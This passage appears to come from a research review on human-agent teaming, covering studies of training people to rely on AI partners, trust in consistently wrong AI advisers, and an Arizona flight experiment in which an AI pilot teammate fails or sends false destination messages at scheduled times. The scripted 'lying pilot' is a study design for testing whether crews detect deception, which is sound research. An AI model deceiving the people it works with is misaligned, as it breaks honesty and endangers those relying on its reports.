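Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, compared guided practice with learning at one's own pace. Participants who received early guidance on how to use an AI partner's help worked with the partner more robustly and tended to score higher. Using the help had the greatest effect in the highest-stakes periods of the game. This supports teaching people when to rely on an agent, but recovering from its mistakes is a different skill. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026)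 examines more broadly whether people can efficiently learn the skills needed to work with AI agents. The Arizona experiment still seems unusual in testing trained crews with a teammate that fails at scheduled times.

More recent evidence on AI advisers suggests that such training should include feedback on whether the system was right. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only if they learned the correct answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

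The Arizona crews got some feedback of this kind in normal flight, because a wrong altitude could spoil a photograph. A false message about the destination had no immediate bad effect, so a crew had to check it against the distance on the screen. Trainers could have crews practice this check in several short flights, some with an honest pilot and some with a lying one, and tell them after each flight whether the pilot had lied. The honest flights would also show whether the training had made crews better at recognizing deception or just quicker to report the pilot.
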